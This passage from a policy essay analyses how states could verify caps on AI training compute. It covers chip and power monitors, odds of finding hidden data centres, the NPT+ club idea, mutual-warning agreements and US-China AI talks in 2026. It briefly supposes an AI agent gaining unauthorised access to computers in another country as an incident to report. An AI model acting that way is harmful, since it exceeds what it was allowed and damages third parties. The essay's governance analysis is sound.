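Some taps and sensors could be added to existing data centres, so owners wouldn't have to replace their chips. This matters because old chips could still be used to exceed a fixed FLOP limit. A meter that only records power use can't shut a data centre down. Baker and colleagues are cautious about combining verification with enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

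The distinction is somewhat blurry. Baker and colleagues classify flexHEG as a kind of network tap, even though its processor would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. The strongest taps would also be less easy to add, because they would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chip.

Moving the monitor outside the chip also creates a new opportunity for spying. The traffic between chips can include the weights of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and someone could steal them by hiding a transmitter in the monitor. States would probably have to keep the monitors inside the data centre, examine everything that left it, and let only agreed results out.

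A separate monitor detects less than one inside the chip. A power meter can't distinguish two programs that use the same amount of power, and a network tap can't detect calculations that stay within a single chip, so on-chip functions could eventually provide more exact measurements. Separate equipment still seems like the better starting point for rivals, provided they can accept a larger margin of error.

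### How long could a hidden data centre last?

None of these instruments can monitor a building that inspectors don't know exists. Other states would have to find it and respond within the breakout time, a requirement that Emery-Xu and colleagues treat as a test of any verified limit.

Suppose a state accepts a cap and then hides 50,000 H100s. They could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 289 days. The other states have four main ways to find them:

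- **Power use.** At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the facility would draw 70 megawatts. The grid operator would notice, but it may answer to the government that is cheating. A steelworks can use as much power, so the figure alone wouldn't prove anything.
- **Satellite images.** Koopmanschap and Barten put the level for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, so a single new building should be visible. The state could divide the chips among eight sites of just under 9 megawatts, if it could train efficiently across them, or build inside an existing factory.
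- **Chip accounts.** Fifty thousand H100s are only about 0.25 per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain untraced even after an investigation, so the accounts might show nothing unusual.
- **Informants.** Suppose 300 people know the facility's purpose, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of telling a foreign government. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78 per cent. If the individual chance is 0.05 per cent, the total is only 14 per cent.

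The figures for informants are illustrative, and history gives reasons to doubt the higher one. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but its first senior defector reached the West only in 1989, more than 15 years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. The case of Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow is more encouraging, because Western intelligence agencies found it during construction and their governments revealed it in September 2009, before it had enriched any uranium.

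Construction time helps the inspectors. The following table assumes that the state needs 18 months to build the facility, that other states need three months to respond, and that the chance of discovery is the same throughout. It shows how likely they are to discover the project in time:

| Chance of discovery in a year | Builds the facility in secret | Already has the facility |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 58% |
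| 20% | 37% | 11% |

In the first column, inspectors have just over two years to discover the project in time to respond. In the second, they have six and a half months, because the state already had the building and chips before the agreement began. A thorough inventory when the agreement begins may therefore help more than better satellites later.

An 80 per cent annual chance that at least one of the four methods succeeds isn't implausible if they work independently, since each would need only a one-in-three chance of success in a year (1 − (2/3)^4 ≈ 0.80). But they probably aren't independent, because a state that builds underground can defeat satellites and keep witnesses away, and a government that controls its press and its power company can greatly weaken two of the other methods.

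Scholars disagree about whether states could usefully limit undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden clusters equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues expect mandatory reports, power records, challenge inspections, and the work of intelligence agencies and police to bring most chips under monitoring. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem that each of their verification layers must solve.

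The size of the cap changes what those hidden chips could do:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 58 days | 4 years |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 12 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6 days | 145 days |

MIRI's limit could still work, even though no state could discover and respond to a violation within hours. Going over 10^24 FLOP would give the violator a model weaker than ones already available, and breakout would require a much more powerful one. Because the cap is low, a violator would have to go far past it to get a dangerous model, and inspectors could act at any point before then.

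The ban on large unmonitored clusters also makes inspectors' work easier. They wouldn't have to find out what 50,000 hidden chips were computing, because hiding the chips would already break the agreement. But they would have many places to check. Sixteen H100s need about 22 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect, and 100 groups of that size could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days.

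Better algorithms shorten all these times. If efficiency triples in a year, the 289-day run takes about 96 days. A state without a facility still has to build one, so the chance of finding it in time falls only a little. But a state that already has a hidden facility would finish in about three months, which is as long as others need to respond, so inspectors would have almost no time to find it.

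### What else would a cap have to survive?

A cap that passes the timing test could still fail if states don't agree on what they are limiting. A FLOP cap meets this requirement fairly well, provided states also agree on who may adjust the number.

The parties to a treaty must be able to tolerate its monitoring. The shared data centre responds most directly to the trade-off between transparency and security, because it would be designed to limit what the other side learns to a yes or no. Even so, an inspector who installs a meter sees a data centre's location, size and staff, and a "yes" is itself valuable to a military planner.

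For verification to reassure rivals, the benefit of cheating must also be small, as it was for hiding a few warheads. If one training run could leave rivals far behind, even a 96 per cent chance of detection might not reassure anyone. People disagree about whether the technology makes such a lead possible, and better inspections can't resolve that disagreement.

Finally, someone has to respond when a country breaks the rules. A small country could lose its supply of chips. If the violator were the United States or China, the other members could impose sanctions, abandon the cap themselves, or attack the facility. Abandoning the cap might be the only credible threat, and it would be a weak one if the violator were already far ahead.

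MIRI's draft gives the leading role to an Executive Council that begins with the United States and China. This makes sense if both are determined to prevent superintelligence, because few other states could resist them together. It offers much less protection if one of them changes its mind. The combined designs are therefore better at detecting violations than at providing a way to respond to them.

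### Would the leading states let monitors in?

Emery-Xu and colleagues are doubtful and Baker is more hopeful, though both rely on the nuclear record. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Oxford researchers, adds that better verification can change what is politically possible. Its example is the INF Treaty, where new ways of checking missiles widened the range of agreements negotiators could consider.

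These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the historical argument concerns what states accepted when verification meant showing things to foreign inspectors. If cryptography and separate monitors let states prove compliance while revealing much less, that history becomes a weaker guide to what they would accept. But the sceptics have no counterexample to answer yet, because nobody has demonstrated such a system in a data centre that a government considers vital to its security.

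Baker and colleagues also expect political attitudes to depend on events, such as an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss, or an experiment that clearly demonstrates a severe threat. The Cuban Missile Crisis helped produce a hotline and a partial test ban within a year, but inspections of missile bases took another quarter of a century. After a frightening AI incident, leaders may want an agreement long before engineers can build the equipment to verify it.

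That delay is a good reason to develop the equipment early, even for people who think a treaty is unlikely. Pilot projects would show whether the devices worked and how much they revealed. The pilots could begin with allied countries or volunteer companies, and wouldn't commit anyone to a cap.

### Can a club avoid the problem?

Under NPT+, members of a club would not need most inspections of one another, but only if they could safely go without limits on themselves. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, that depends on whether the returns to extra capability eventually diminish.

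Scher and colleagues reject the idea because they think any developer who reaches superintelligence too early could endanger everyone, including its own country. On this view, a small club would still contain the most dangerous developers. They also argue that limiting only the leaders would fail because others would catch up. The nearest Chinese company might do so about six months into an American pause, and someone else might do so a couple of years into a pause by both the United States and China.

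A cap on the leaders and non-proliferation may therefore each require the other. Without non-proliferation, a country outside the agreement could overtake the capped leaders. If the members of a non-proliferation club remain dangerous to one another, they need a cap, and with it the verification they had hoped to avoid. The club could do without a cap only if better AI brought diminishing returns or its members were very careful.

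If a club adopted a cap, its register of exported chips could become a treaty document once the exporters declared their own chips and let others check them. This would be a large political step, though it would require fairly little technical change.

### Warning each other instead

In August 2026 Daley proposed a weaker bargain based on mutual warning, in which each state has to tell the other side when something dangerous happens. A state wouldn't have to show that nothing prohibited is happening anywhere on its territory, as it would under a cap. It also wouldn't have to give up any capability, so it would risk less by joining.

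Verification would be easier in one respect, because a state that receives a warning has a particular event to investigate. But silence could mean either that nothing has happened or that the other government is hiding something, and finding out which would require much the same monitoring as verifying a cap. A missed warning would usually do less harm than a missed breakout, though, because the state that should have been warned would still be free to develop its own AI and defences.

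Nuclear agreements on reporting accidents are good precedents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about accidents that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 shows the weakness of relying on a government's willingness to report. The Soviet Union announced it only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within months, states agreed to a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

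Neighbouring countries may be unable to detect an AI incident, particularly one inside a laboratory. But if an AI agent breaks into computers abroad, the victims may notice before the developer does. A warning could then stop them from mistaking an accident for an attack. Mutual warning is well suited to preventing such mistakes, but it does very little about a government that deliberately builds a more powerful system than its rivals.

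### What have American and Chinese experts proposed?

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published recommendations on military AI. Both had taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, describes their recommendations. These appear to come from Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, a two-author article with an American and a Chinese perspective.

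Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and health care, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

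These proposals are norms of use with a way to communicate in a crisis. In that respect they are closer to the norms in NPT+ than to arms-control verification. The Straits Times describes no inspections, chip counts or limits on training, so the word "safeguards" in the headline could wrongly suggest something like IAEA safeguards.

The hotline would also work only if someone answered it. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. An automated cyberattack could do its damage in minutes, so the hotline would need officers with permission to use it.

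### Where the talks stood in December 2026

The U.S. and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, but not to limit its development. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In September they met in Washington and added a plan for a channel to report AI incidents.

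The American announcement called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese one called them the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which otherwise say almost the same thing. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the governments had agreed to prevent superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

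Before the next presidential meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and a direct way to warn of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared tests could help the US and China describe a danger in the same terms. They would also be useful for a future treaty, though they wouldn't establish which models a state has.

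Most practical details of the incident channel were still unsettled. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on when to tell each other. One likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

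After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. The public account therefore came only from the US side, and it did not define a "major" operation or how much a human must do.

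The promise would also be very difficult to verify. A camera in a command centre might show an officer pressing a button without showing whether the officer had time to question the machine's advice. The Oxford report rates rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable now and predicts only limited progress after five years. Its outlook is better for rules on data centres, but the two governments had not adopted such rules. They seem to have chosen a promise that revealed very little to the other side.

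Policy experts disagreed about how ambitious the US-China dialogue should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted it to seek constraints on Chinese AI development and modest constraints on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objected that this treated the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation, and said even formal red lines were too much to expect in the next phase. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the governments at least to explore slowing frontier development together. After the September summit, McGuire said its limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

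Trump's public position made a cap seem unlikely any time soon. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also said people had to be careful with it. Export controls continued during the talks. Bessent told CNBC the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

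Public reports left it unclear whether the dialogue had held the formal round due in November. Neither government had announced that it would let the other monitor its data centres. Washington was still using hardware controls to restrict China's computing power without offering any evidence about US computing power.
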